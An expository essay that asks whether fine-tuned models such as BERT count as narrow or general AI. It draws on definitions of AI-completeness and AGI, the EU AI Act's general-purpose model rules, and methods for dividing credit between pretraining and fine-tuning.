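# Classifying pretrained-then-fine-tuned models as narrow or general systems

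## Fine-tuned models and the dispute over AI-complete tasks

An AI-complete task is one that researchers believe only a generally intelligent system could do, meaning a system that can handle almost any kind of problem, as a person can. Understanding ordinary language, translating it and seeing as well as a human have all been called AI-complete. Computers now do much of this work, but many of the first systems to do it well did only one job each, and few people at the time would have called them generally intelligent.

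Researchers disagree about what that record shows. Some credit specialised systems and conclude that the tasks never needed general intelligence. Others credit a change in how developers train models, from modest sets of examples for one task to enormous collections of text on many subjects. Models trained first on broad text and then on a small set of examples for a single job are hard to classify. Both sides can count these models as evidence for their view, and much of the disagreement is about which side is right to do so.

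### Where the term comes from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete". Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a study of AI models of international politics, credits Montalvo in a footnote and defines a problem as AI-complete if it is as hard as the central problem of AI, "making computers as intelligent as people".

Montalvo modeled the term "AI-complete" on NP-completeness, a notion from the theory of computation. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A computer can quickly convert any problem in NP into any NP-complete problem, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. By this analogy, a machine that fully understood language would already have what it needed for the rest of AI.

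Mathematicians prove that a problem is NP-complete, whereas people usually call a task AI-complete because it looks that hard. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed a formal definition, which Alex_Altair and Costanza R summarise in *AI-Complete*. Under this definition, humans must be able to solve the problem, and every other AI problem must be convertible into it in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size). *AI-Complete* adds that most people use the term informally, to convey how difficult a problem is. The label is therefore a fallible forecast of what a task will require.

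Vision and language were the standard examples of *AI-complete* tasks, and the 1993 text of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists both. According to the glossary, each seems separable from the rest of intelligence, but every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the task appeared to demand. Machine translation was called AI-complete for a similar reason. To translate "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large" into French, a translator has to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun for "it", and so has to know that the trophy is the thing that is too large. The translator can work this out from knowledge of trophies and suitcases, but not from grammar alone. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense, consists of sentences like this one, and *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and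 Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (Ruan, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) also describes it as AI-complete.

Mallery called the understanding of natural-language text AI-complete, but expected steadily better language programs to arrive before the full solution. In the meantime, people would reword texts to suit what the programs could handle. A program that handles simplified English therefore does not contradict the label. The dispute starts when a system does the task, or a respected test of it, about as well as people do.

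Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, defines the term by the methods used to build a system rather than by what the finished system can do. A problem is AI-complete if the methods that produce a solver for it would also produce a solver for any other problem requiring intelligence, even if the first solver can't handle those other problems itself. Tic-tac-toe fails this test because knowing how to build a perfect player doesn't help in building a system that produces original mathematics. Chow doubted that chess or Go would pass either, and conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can comfortably follow is AI-complete. The distinction between a system and the methods used to build it matters for models trained in two stages.

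### The narrow reading and the general reading

According to the narrow reading, task-specific systems solved tasks that had been labeled AI-complete, so the label was wrong and the tasks only appeared to require general AI. Chess offers a precedent, though few people would defend calling it AI-complete. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet it could not adapt to a new strategy on the fly, according to the magazine Distillations. A program that only translates looks like a similar case.

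The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a related warning. According to TechTalks' *4 key misunderstandings in AI* (2021), Mitchell considers it a fallacy to place narrow and general intelligence on a continuum. People see a machine do something amazing in one area and assume that the whole field has moved that much closer to general AI. Mitchell's warning weakens the inference that general AI is near because a machine has solved a particular task, but it does not commit Mitchell to classifying any particular task as narrow. The example TechTalks used to illustrate the point is now dated. In 2021, there were good systems for translation and for answering specific questions, but none could keep a long, open-ended conversation coherent. Chat assistants now do all three with one model.

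Supporters of the general reading cite that development as evidence for their view that AI-complete tasks were solved only once broadly trained models were available. They can argue that the old forecasts were close to right, because language tasks did need wide background knowledge, and training on broad text finally supplied it. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) credits large pretrained models that handle many open-ended problems with reviving interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) recounts that a group at Microsoft went further and thought it reasonable to view GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, as an "early (yet still incomplete)" AGI.

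The general reading does not depend on that last judgement, however. Calling a model generally intelligent is a much stronger claim than saying that its developers trained it broadly. Someone could accept that only broadly trained models have solved translation and still deny that any of them was an AGI. Neither reading has to hold for every task, since specialised models may have solved one task and broad models another.

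The difference affects what sort of AI people need to build. If narrow systems keep doing tasks that were thought to require general intelligence, they may provide much of its benefit with less risk, because a system that does one job has little ability to form and pursue plans outside that job, and its developers know what to test it on. If only broad models can do these tasks, people will have to get the benefits from systems that also have many abilities they didn't ask for.

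In *Reframing superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, described in detail an economy of separate AI systems. These "comprehensive AI services" perform tasks for people and together cover what a single general agent could do, including developing new services. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that the C for "comprehensive" plays the role of the G in AGI. The proposal is not a pure case for narrow AI. Some of the services are broad, and Drexler expects the resulting capabilities to bring new risks as well as opportunities. One economic objection is that somebody would still have a reason to build an open-ended agent, even in a world full of good specialised services, because an agent that could simply be told to earn money, with little supervision, would be valuable to its owner.

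Fine-tuned models complicate the safety argument further. A specialist fine-tuned from a broad model may be harmless in use, but someone had to build the broad model first, and any danger that comes with breadth was present from that point on. Examples of such specialists would therefore be weaker evidence that narrow systems alone can provide the benefits of AI than examples of systems that were narrow from the start.

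### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by showing it examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Most of the terms in this dispute describe which examples they use and in what order.

Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, and it uses broad data not chosen for the task in question. For example, Google researchers pretrained BERT, a model they introduced in 2018, by hiding some of the words in a large body of ordinary text and training the network to fill them in from the words on either side. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Neither task requires anyone to label the data, because the text itself contains the answers. To fill the gap in "She put the milk back in the ___", it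 helps to know some English grammar and something about kitchens. The model at the end of this stage is called the base model.

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a task or behaviour. It starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts them using the new examples. Stanford HAI's *What is Fine-Tuning?* gives the example of adapting a general language model to medical terminology or legal documents.

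Ruan and colleagues applied this procedure to BERT for the Winograd Schema Challenge. They wrote two versions of each test sentence, replacing the pronoun with a different candidate in each. One version of the earlier example ends "because the trophy is too large" and the other "because the brown suitcase is too large". They then used BERT's ability to judge whether one sentence follows another to score which ending was the more probable continuation. They fine-tuned BERT on 1,882 other sentences with ambiguous pronouns, for which people had already marked the right answers, making up to 15 passes through the set. Fine-tuning raised the larger version of BERT from 52.0% correct, close to chance, to 68.1%.

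A developer who trains a model from scratch skips the broad stage, starting from random weights and training only on the task's own data. As Stanford HAI notes, this takes massive amounts of data and computing power, which is a large part of the appeal of fine-tuning. The larger BERT has 348 million weights, and a network of that size seems unlikely to learn English, let alone common sense, from only 1,882 sentences.

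Developers can also give a model a task without training it for that task. In zero-shot testing, the tester describes the task in the prompt (the model's input text) and gives no examples. In few-shot testing, the prompt also includes a few worked examples. Neither method changes the model's weights. *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence* (2023) describes large language models as able to do a wide range of demanding tasks through prompting alone.

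Prompting relies on the fact that many language models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. If a user writes "The French word for cheese is", a good prediction of what comes next is a translation. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) states that a good enough language model should be able to do any AI task, provided that the user can find a prompt that makes the task part of predicting the next token. OpenAI's researchers pursued this idea in 2020 with GPT-3, which they made as large as they could in weights, training text and computing power. But this reasoning does not guarantee good results, according to the same 2025 work. Testers have to find out whether a model can perform a given task zero-shot.

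### Why a tuned model is hard to place

The difficulty shows most clearly when the tuned BERT stands between two systems that are easier to classify.

| System | Broad pretraining | Training for a task or behaviour | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system trained from scratch | None | Sentences paired with their translations | Translation |
| BERT after tuning on pronoun sentences | Hidden words and sentence order in broad text | 1,882 labelled sentences | Working out what a pronoun refers to |
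| Chat model | Next-token prediction on broad text | Human feedback on its responses to instructions | Whatever the user asks |

A translation system trained only on sentence pairs is narrow on almost any definition, because its data, training and use all concern translation. If it translates as well as a professional, that clearly supports the narrow reading.

A chat model is also fine-tuned, but it is much more general. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* explains that developers fine-tune a large language model with human feedback, rewarding the kinds of responses that people prefer, until it follows instructions in conversation. This training teaches the model a way of responding that applies to nearly every request. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't make a model narrow by itself, and the classification also has to depend on what the developers tuned the model for.

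The tuned BERT was pretrained on broad text, like the chat model, but has a single purpose, like the translation system. A supporter of the general reading can point out that almost everything it draws on, from English grammar to facts about suitcases, came from that text. A supporter of the narrow reading can answer that the base model did little better than guessing at these sentences until it was trained on similar ones, and that the finished model has one use. Both descriptions are accurate. Chow's definition adds a third possibility, because pretraining followed by fine-tuning can be applied to a great many tasks even when each resulting model does only one.

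The two sides are classifying different things, so more facts about BERT would not settle the dispute. The first step has to be choosing what to classify, which might be the finished model, its base model or the method that produced it, and a criterion for calling it general. The second is to measure how much each training stage contributed to the model's success. The third is to test the tuned model on tasks outside its speciality to see how much breadth it kept. Models that appear general also need to be checked for training on the task at issue, since their developers may have included it. Counting comes last, because the same results can yield different totals under different counting rules.

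## Choosing what to classify and what counts as general

Someone classifying the fine-tuned BERT as narrow or general could be judging at least five things: the finished weights, the base model, the training recipe, the deployed product or the achievement itself. The label depends on which one they choose and how they define generality.

### One BERT, five objects

Ruan and colleagues used the final fine-tuned weights for one task, working out what a pronoun refers to. On that evidence the weights are narrow, although only further tests could show what else the network can still do.

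The base model is the same network before fine-tuning, when it did little better than guess. Other developers could fine-tune the same weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or to find the answer to a question in a passage of text. "General" is a more natural label for the base model because it has no single use, but it does none of these jobs well until someone fine-tunes it.

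Chow's definition applies to the training recipe, which looks general because it works for many tasks. Part of that generality comes from people, who have to pick each new task, collect labelled examples and check the result.

The deployed product is what a user gets, and it may do more than the model inside it. Ruan and colleagues ran an experiment and did not sell a product, but a company could put their network inside a translation program to help it choose between "il" and "elle". Users would then see a program that translates. A product can also do less than its model, as when a company puts a chat model behind a web page with one text box and a button marked "translate". EU law separates the model from the product. According to the European Commission's online FAQ on the AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

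The achievement is the score of 68.1% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. A score has no abilities, so it cannot be narrow or general in the way that a system can. People who call a result a victory for narrow AI are making a claim about what it took to produce it. This score served a narrow purpose, but producing it took a broadly pretrained network as well as a small set of sentences for one task.

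What to classify depends on the question. Calling a task AI-complete predicts that only a generally intelligent system can do it, so testing that prediction means examining whatever system did the task. If a fine-tuned network does the task well, and neither it nor its base model is generally intelligent, the prediction was wrong. Supporters of the general reading often have a different claim in mind, that nobody could have built the network without broad pretraining. That claim is about the base model and the training recipe, and it can be true even if the prediction was false.

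### Range of tasks

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave one influential definition of generality in "Levels of AGI" (2023), a framework that rates systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports their definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance.

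The performance scale ranks systems against skilled adults. A system is "Competent" at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The generality scale has only two categories. A narrow system does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), give DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as an example of "Virtuoso Narrow AI" under this scheme.

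The tuned BERT is narrow too, and at a much lower level, since most adults find the pronoun sentences easy. Its pretraining doesn't affect the label because, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, whatever process lies behind it. A network trained from scratch on pronoun sentences would get the same label if it had reached the same 68.1%. The definition is therefore suited to classifying finished weights or a product, but it is of little use for deciding whether broad training was necessary.

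Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two categories and propose five levels, the highest for systems that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the scheme of Morris and colleagues but adds a "broad" category between narrow and general, for a diverse set of complex tasks across several domains. These extra levels would help classify a model tuned for medicine that could answer exam questions, summarise notes and draft letters to patients, but the tuned BERT stays at or near the bottom however many levels there are.

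A harder problem is deciding which tasks belong in the range. Working out what a pronoun refers to could count as one task, as a separate task for each language, or as a small part of a larger task such as reading. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind framework, argues that existing benchmarks do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. A system can look more or less general depending on which tasks the testers include.

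### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. He argues that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, a developer can produce a system that is very good at any number of tasks but can barely generalise beyond them. A measure of intelligence must therefore account for what the system started with (its priors), how much experience it needed, and how far the new situations differ from those it has already met.

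This definition does not fit the finished weights very well, because they stay fixed once tuning stops, and the network then has a skill but no longer acquires new ones. Chollet describes skill as merely the output of the process of intelligence, and the tuned BERT is an output in that sense. The base model and the fine-tuning procedure together acquired the skill.

How efficient that learner was depends on where the judge starts counting its training data. Ruan and colleagues raised the score by 16.1 percentage points with 1,882 sentences, a small amount by machine learning standards, but the base model had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. That text is part of the learner's priors if the judge treats the base model as the learner, and experience if the judge treats the whole recipe, starting from random weights, as the learner. Chollet asks for a correction in both cases,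 and would compare an AI with people only if they had similar prior knowledge. A person who solves a Winograd schema has also read and heard a great deal of language, though far less than a large language model is trained on.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also favours speed of adaptation to new tasks as the measure. It rejects the definition by Morris and colleagues because no system with finite resources could perform directly at or above human level across such a wide range. On this view, a tuned specialist is not a disappointing result, since a highly adaptable system would produce specialists all the time and would be judged by how quickly it could produce new ones.

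### Adaptability

Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for a model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Their examples include BERT and GPT-3. The definition applies to base models, and BERT before tuning easily meets it. A BERT model tuned on pronoun sentences is one of the adapted models, and it is slight evidence that the base model is a foundation model.

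Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" to convey that such models are "critically central yet incomplete". A foundation model can therefore fall far short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Foundation models in brief* (2022) also says that developers can adapt these models with small amounts of labelled data, and that the models can do some tasks from a prompt alone, but that the models of the time did not come close to AGI.

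### Matching an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets a much more demanding standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It adapts the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people, covering abilities such as reading and writing, memory, and speed, and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%.

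The tuned BERT and its base model would both score close to zero. The definition is more informative about chat models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, notes that the systems tested in 2025 had a "jagged" profile, doing very well in areas that depend on knowledge and badly in some basic ones, above all long-term memory storage. Those systems did not pass, because Hendrycks and colleagues require parity across the whole profile. A judge who uses this standard will find that none of the AI-complete tasks solved by 2025 was solved by an AGI, which makes the narrow reading true almost by definition. The standard also puts a chat model in the same category as a model specialized for pronouns, so it can't show which of the two is more general.

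According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify in their definition whether it is enough for a system to perform well when a person prompts it. If that is not enough, a great many tuned models fail to meet the definition, however broad their abilities, because most of them do only what someone has set them up to do.

### Broad data and general ability

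Definitions that mention training data can lead readers to count a model as general just because its data were general. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, comes close to this in its guidance *General-purpose AI models*. It contrasts specialised models, which developers train for one narrow task such as spotting faulty parts on a production line, with general-purpose models, which they train on very large amounts of data with no specific task in mind. BERT would count as general under this distinction.

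The breadth of a model's training data is an unreliable guide to whether the model is general. BERT's training text covered a huge range of subjects, yet it could not follow an instruction. Given the request "Summarise this letter in two sentences", it could suggest a word for a blank in the request or estimate whether another sentence was likely to come next, but it could not write the summary. A user could get at some of its knowledge by rephrasing a question as a blank to fill, such as "Paris is the capital of ___". GPT-3 also learned from broad text but could attempt many tasks from a description, so the breadth of the data cannot explain the difference by itself. The training task and the scale of training also mattered.

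Critics of the general reading can build on this. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a narrow system as one that typically needs people to reprogram or reconfigure it when its task or environment changes slightly. Base BERT fits that description, because somebody has to gather labelled reviews and train it again to move it from pronouns to film reviews. One of the definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* also lists "instructability" as a dimension of general intelligence, alongside topics, tasks, modalities and languages, and BERT lacks it entirely. The critics conclude that BERT is a reusable component, like an electric motor, which we don't usually call a general machine just because it can drive a fan, a drill or a train.

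Supporters of the general reading can reply that reusability across tasks is the generality at issue. A motor supplies the same rotation to every appliance, and the rest of the appliance does the specialised work. BERT supplies knowledge of grammar, word meanings and everyday situations, which is much of what people thought made language AI-complete. Bommasani and colleagues point out that every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model, which would be hard to explain if the foundation model had no real influence on what the adapted models do.

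The disagreement is about who adapts the model to a new task. A chat model switches from translating to summarising when its user types a different sentence. With BERT, a developer has to choose the new task, find examples and run the training, so much of the flexibility belongs to the developer. So the critics seem right that BERT was not a general system. The reply is still a good one, but it supports a claim about how people came to build the specialist models, and its strength depends on how much of those models' performance came from pretraining.

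### The European Union's rules

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a model counts as general determines whether a company has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act applies these duties to "general-purpose AI models", which it defines by ability, as models that display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

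Because a model's abilities are difficult to check in every case, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this threshold because it is typical for a model with a billion weights and a large training set. Its draft had proposed 10²², according to the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission concedes that the amount of computation is an imperfect proxy for generality.

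BERT is nowhere near the threshold. For language models of the usual kind, the Commission estimates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in training. With roughly 340 million weights, the larger BERT would need about 49 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run among the Commission's worked examples used 36 trillion, and Google pretrained BERT on a few billion words, repeated many times. Nor did Google build BERT to generate text. A base model that Bommasani and colleagues chose as a leading example of a foundation model is therefore not, on this test, a general-purpose AI model.

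The test has exceptions in both directions. A smaller model qualifies if it turns out to be unusually general, and a larger one escapes if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. To illustrate the second exception, the European Commission imagines several models that each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times the threshold:

| Model trained specifically for | Meets the compute and output test? | General-purpose if it can do only that? |
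|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | Yes | No |
| Generating music with lyrics | Yes | No |
| Playing chess or video games | No, because of its output | No |
| Modelling weather | No, because of its output | No |

The examples do not include translation. The closest is speech transcription, where the model also takes in language and produces text. By the same reasoning, a network that can only translate would probably fall outside the rules, however much compute was used to train it. The Commission expects a model trained on a broad range of text with the same 10²⁴ FLOP to fall within them. Classification in these cases depends on what the model can do, and compute provides a first estimate.

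If a company fine-tunes its own general-purpose model, the result is legally the same model, even if the company releases it under a new name. The European Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run and including everything the same company later does to it. In its FAQ, the Commission admits that it is currently hard to say which changes should create a new model, and explains that it chose this rule to give companies legal certainty.

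When a different company does the tuning, it takes on the duties of a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the tuner trains all the weights of the same network, P is the same on both sides and the comparison reduces to

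D(tuning) > D(original) ÷ 3.

One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 1.54 billion weights and 18 trillion training tokens. A tuner would have to use more than a third as many tokens, or 6 trillion, to exceed the limit. Ruan and colleagues trained BERT on 1,882 sentences for up to 15 passes, so it processed at most 28,230 sentences, counting repeats. If a tuner can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In its *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the Commission says that most fine-tuning will stay below the limit. A tuner who exceeds it mostly has to document only the changes.

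The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that predates the guidelines, notes that a model tuned to be particularly good at one task may still be general enough to qualify as general-purpose. Its classification could then depend on what it can still do outside that task. The rules also seem to treat similar products differently according to their history. A transcription model trained from scratch would fall outside them because its abilities are limited. If a company instead tuned its own general-purpose model into an equally limited transcriber, the result would still count as a version of the original under the rule about a model's life, because both come from the same pretraining run.

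The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Lawmakers changed other parts of the Act that year, including by postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems (Mayer Brown, 2026). The European Parliament's June press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents the amendments as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions. The Commission's FAQ still gave the 10²³ threshold and the one-third rule in April 2026.

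### The labels side by side

The table pairs each definition with the objects it suits best. Its last row applies the EU guidelines to the model as a whole.

| Object and criterion | Fine-tuned BERT | Translation-only network | Current chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights: range of tasks done well | Narrow | Narrow | General |
| Base model: adaptability to many tasks | General | Has no base model | General |
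| Training recipe: efficiency in learning new skills | Higher if only the pronoun sentences count as experience, much lower if the pretraining text does | Low, because a new task means training again from random weights | Can pick up some tasks from a prompt, after an enormous amount of pretraining |
| Deployed product: parity with a well-educated adult | No | No | No for the systems tested in 2025 |
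| Achievement: what went into it | Broad text and task examples | Task examples only | Broad text and training to follow instructions |
| Model under the EU guidelines | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose if it can only translate | General-purpose |

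## Measuring what pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute

The case for calling a fine-tuned model general is stronger the more its success came from broad pretraining. Comparing its scores before and after fine-tuning is not enough to determine how much pretraining contributed. Pretraining seems to have contributed to the larger BERT's rise from 52.0% to 68.1% on the Winograd sentences, because the 1,882 tuning sentences would probably have taught an untrained network very little, even though the two scores alone would suggest that fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the model's success.

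### Four scores for one task

To separate the two stages, an experimenter needs four versions of the same network and has to test them on the same questions.

| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining | Neither (N): random weights | Fine-tuning only (F): training from scratch on the task's data |
| With pretraining | Pretraining only (P): the base model | Both (B): the tuned model |

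The letters stand for the four scores. N is usually at chance level, since a network with random weights gets about half of two-choice questions right and cannot translate at all. B is the score people cite when they say a model has solved a task.

The with-and-without effect of a stage is the finished model's score minus the score of a model that went through only the other stage. This is B − F for pretraining and B − P for fine-tuning. If B − F is close to zero, the task's own data would have been enough without pretraining.

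Both P and F depend on the experimenter's choices. To measure P, the experimenter has to turn each question into a form that BERT can score, as Ruan and colleagues did, and a better conversion could raise P without any change to the model. F depends on how the experimenter trains from scratch. They could train for the same number of steps as in fine-tuning, continue until the score stops improving, or choose a smaller network that suits a small dataset. These choices can make pretraining look more or less necessary.

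### Dividing the gain

Suppose the four scores are N = 50, P = 50, F = 50 and B = 90. These numbers are invented, but they resemble what happens when a base model cannot yet do a task and there is too little task data to learn from alone. Skipping either pretraining or fine-tuning lowers the score by 40 points. These two drops add up to 80 points, but the total gain from doing both is only 40, so the drops cannot be shares of that gain.

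Another method credits each stage with the rise in score during that stage. The resulting shares add up to the total gain, but they depend on the order in which the stages are counted. In training order, fine-tuning gets all 40 points and pretraining gets none. Starting with the from-scratch model and then adding pretraining would instead give all 40 points to pretraining.

The Shapley value averages over the two orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the winnings of a group among its members. For two training stages it is

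pretraining's credit = ½ [(P − N) + (B − F)]

fine-tuning's credit = ½ [(F − N) + (B − P)].

Adding the two lines cancels P and F and leaves B − N, the whole gain. In the invented case, each stage gets 20 points.

The difficulty comes from the interaction between the stages, which is the amount by which their joint gain exceeds the sum of their separate gains:

I = B − P − F + N.

The with-and-without effects always add up to the gain plus the interaction, I. The Shapley rule credits each stage with what it achieves alone plus half of I. Two more invented cases show how much these measures depend on I.

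| Invented case | N | P | F | B | I | With-and-without effects (pretraining, fine-tuning) | Shapley credit (pretraining, fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage needs the other | 50 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 40, 40 | 20, 20 |
| The stages work independently | 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 0 | 10, 30 | 10, 30 |
| Either stage is enough | 50 | 90 | 90 | 90 | −40 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |

Pretraining has a Shapley credit of 20 both when the task is impossible without it, which supports the general reading, and when the task's data would have sufficed, which supports the narrow reading. A credit share therefore cannot replace the four scores, and B − F is more informative about whether a task required broad training.

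### Why a share is partly a convention

The four scores don't determine how to divide the interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning. Splitting it equally treats the two stages alike, which seems fair, but a judge could also assign all of it to fine-tuning because it came last.

Biologists had a similar argument about heredity and environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for his partner to build with, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin finds it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes and how many from his environment. When causes interact, nothing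 about an individual result determines how much each contributed.

Computing power and the amount of training text are poor measures of how much each stage contributes. Pretraining nearly always uses more of both, so it would get most of the credit for any task, even one where it made no difference.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by studying differences across a population. They asked what proportion of the variation in height is associated with variation in genes. Lewontin replies that the answer describes only that population in its environment. If everyone had the same genes, all the variation would come from the environment, however much genes matter to height. Comparisons between models have the same weakness. A researcher who tunes one base model on ten datasets will find that fine-tuning explains every difference in the scores, because the pretraining never varied. If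 the researcher tuned ten base models on one dataset instead, pretraining would explain every difference.

Lewontin recommends studying what biologists call the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. In one example, he plots the survival of fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures. Many of the lines cross, so a chromosome that does well at one temperature can do badly at another. The equivalent for language models would be a table of scores for many combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning amounts. The four-way comparison is the smallest version of this table. Lewontin allows one exception, where each factor has the same effect at every level of the other. In that case, I = 0, and all the rules considered here give the same shares.

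When two causes act together, it can be possible to say how much each contributed. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, points out that in classical physics it makes sense to ask whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the two can be compared directly. Sober argues that genes and environment are hard to compare in this way because they lack a common unit. There is no general answer to whether switching to another breed of plant is a bigger change than switching to another fertiliser.

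The adjustments made in fine-tuning depend on the weights that pretraining produced, so the two stages lack a clear common unit, even though both consist of small adjustments to the same weights. In this respect, training is more like the growing plant than like a particle, on which the electrical force is the same whether or not gravity also acts.

The measured contributions also depend on the scale. Suppose an untrained model gets 40% of questions wrong, either stage alone reduces this to 20%, and both together reduce it to 10%. In percentage points, each stage alone gains 20 and both together gain 30, so the interaction is −10. In halvings of the error rate, each stage alone gains one and both together gain two, so there is no interaction. Anyone who reports a credit share should state the scale along with the rule.

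### Estimating the effect of skipping a stage

Finding F for a large model requires another expensive training run. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a stage's effect without retraining. It defines the effect as the finished model's performance minus the performance it would have had without that stage's updates. The hypothetical run keeps all the other updates, but they start from different weights. For pretraining, the effect is B − F, with performance measured by the log of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

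To estimate what a training step contributed, the method first records how far that step moved the weights. It then calculates how the later steps would have enlarged, shrunk or redirected that movement, using the curvature of the error around the weights at each step. Finally, it multiplies the resulting change in the final weights by the sensitivity of the model's performance to each weight. The estimate for a whole stage is the sum of the estimates for its steps. Most of the computation does not depend on the test question, so a researcher can do it once and reuse the results.

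As a check, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with all the 4s removed, then inserted a single 4 at step 30. The method estimated that this step had a large positive effect on recognising 4s, including those written by other people, and a slightly negative effect on recognising 9s, which look similar.

They also trained models in three stages, retrained them leaving out one stage at a time, and compared the estimated effects with the real ones across test examples.

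| Task | Correlation, stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic online comments (CivilComments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Recognising blonde hair in photographs (CelebA) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Detecting enlarged hearts in chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The results for comments are impressive, but all three stages were fine-tuning. They started from a version of Google's Gemma 3 that was already pretrained, and used comments that mentioned Christian, black and male identities in turn. Zhang and colleagues did not test what the model would have been like without pretraining. A high correlation also shows only that the estimates rise and fall with the true effects, but to measure how much each stage contributed, the estimates must also be the right size.

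Their mathematical result gives a reason to expect trouble with pretraining. Under some assumptions about the smoothness and stability of training, they prove that

error in the estimate ≤ ½ c D² e^(2ηΛ(K − s)).

D is the total size of the updates in the skipped stage, η is the largest learning rate (which controls the size of each step), and Λ measures the instability of training. K is the last step of training, s is the first step of the stage, and c depends mainly on how smooth the error and the performance measure are. The limit grows exponentially with the number of steps from the start of the stage to the end of training. Pretraining starts at step zero and moves the weights a long way, so both D and K − s are large. This is why the contributions of early stages are the hardest to estimate. But the formula gives only an upper limit, and actual errors may be far below it. In the X-ray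 experiment, the last stage had the worst correlation.

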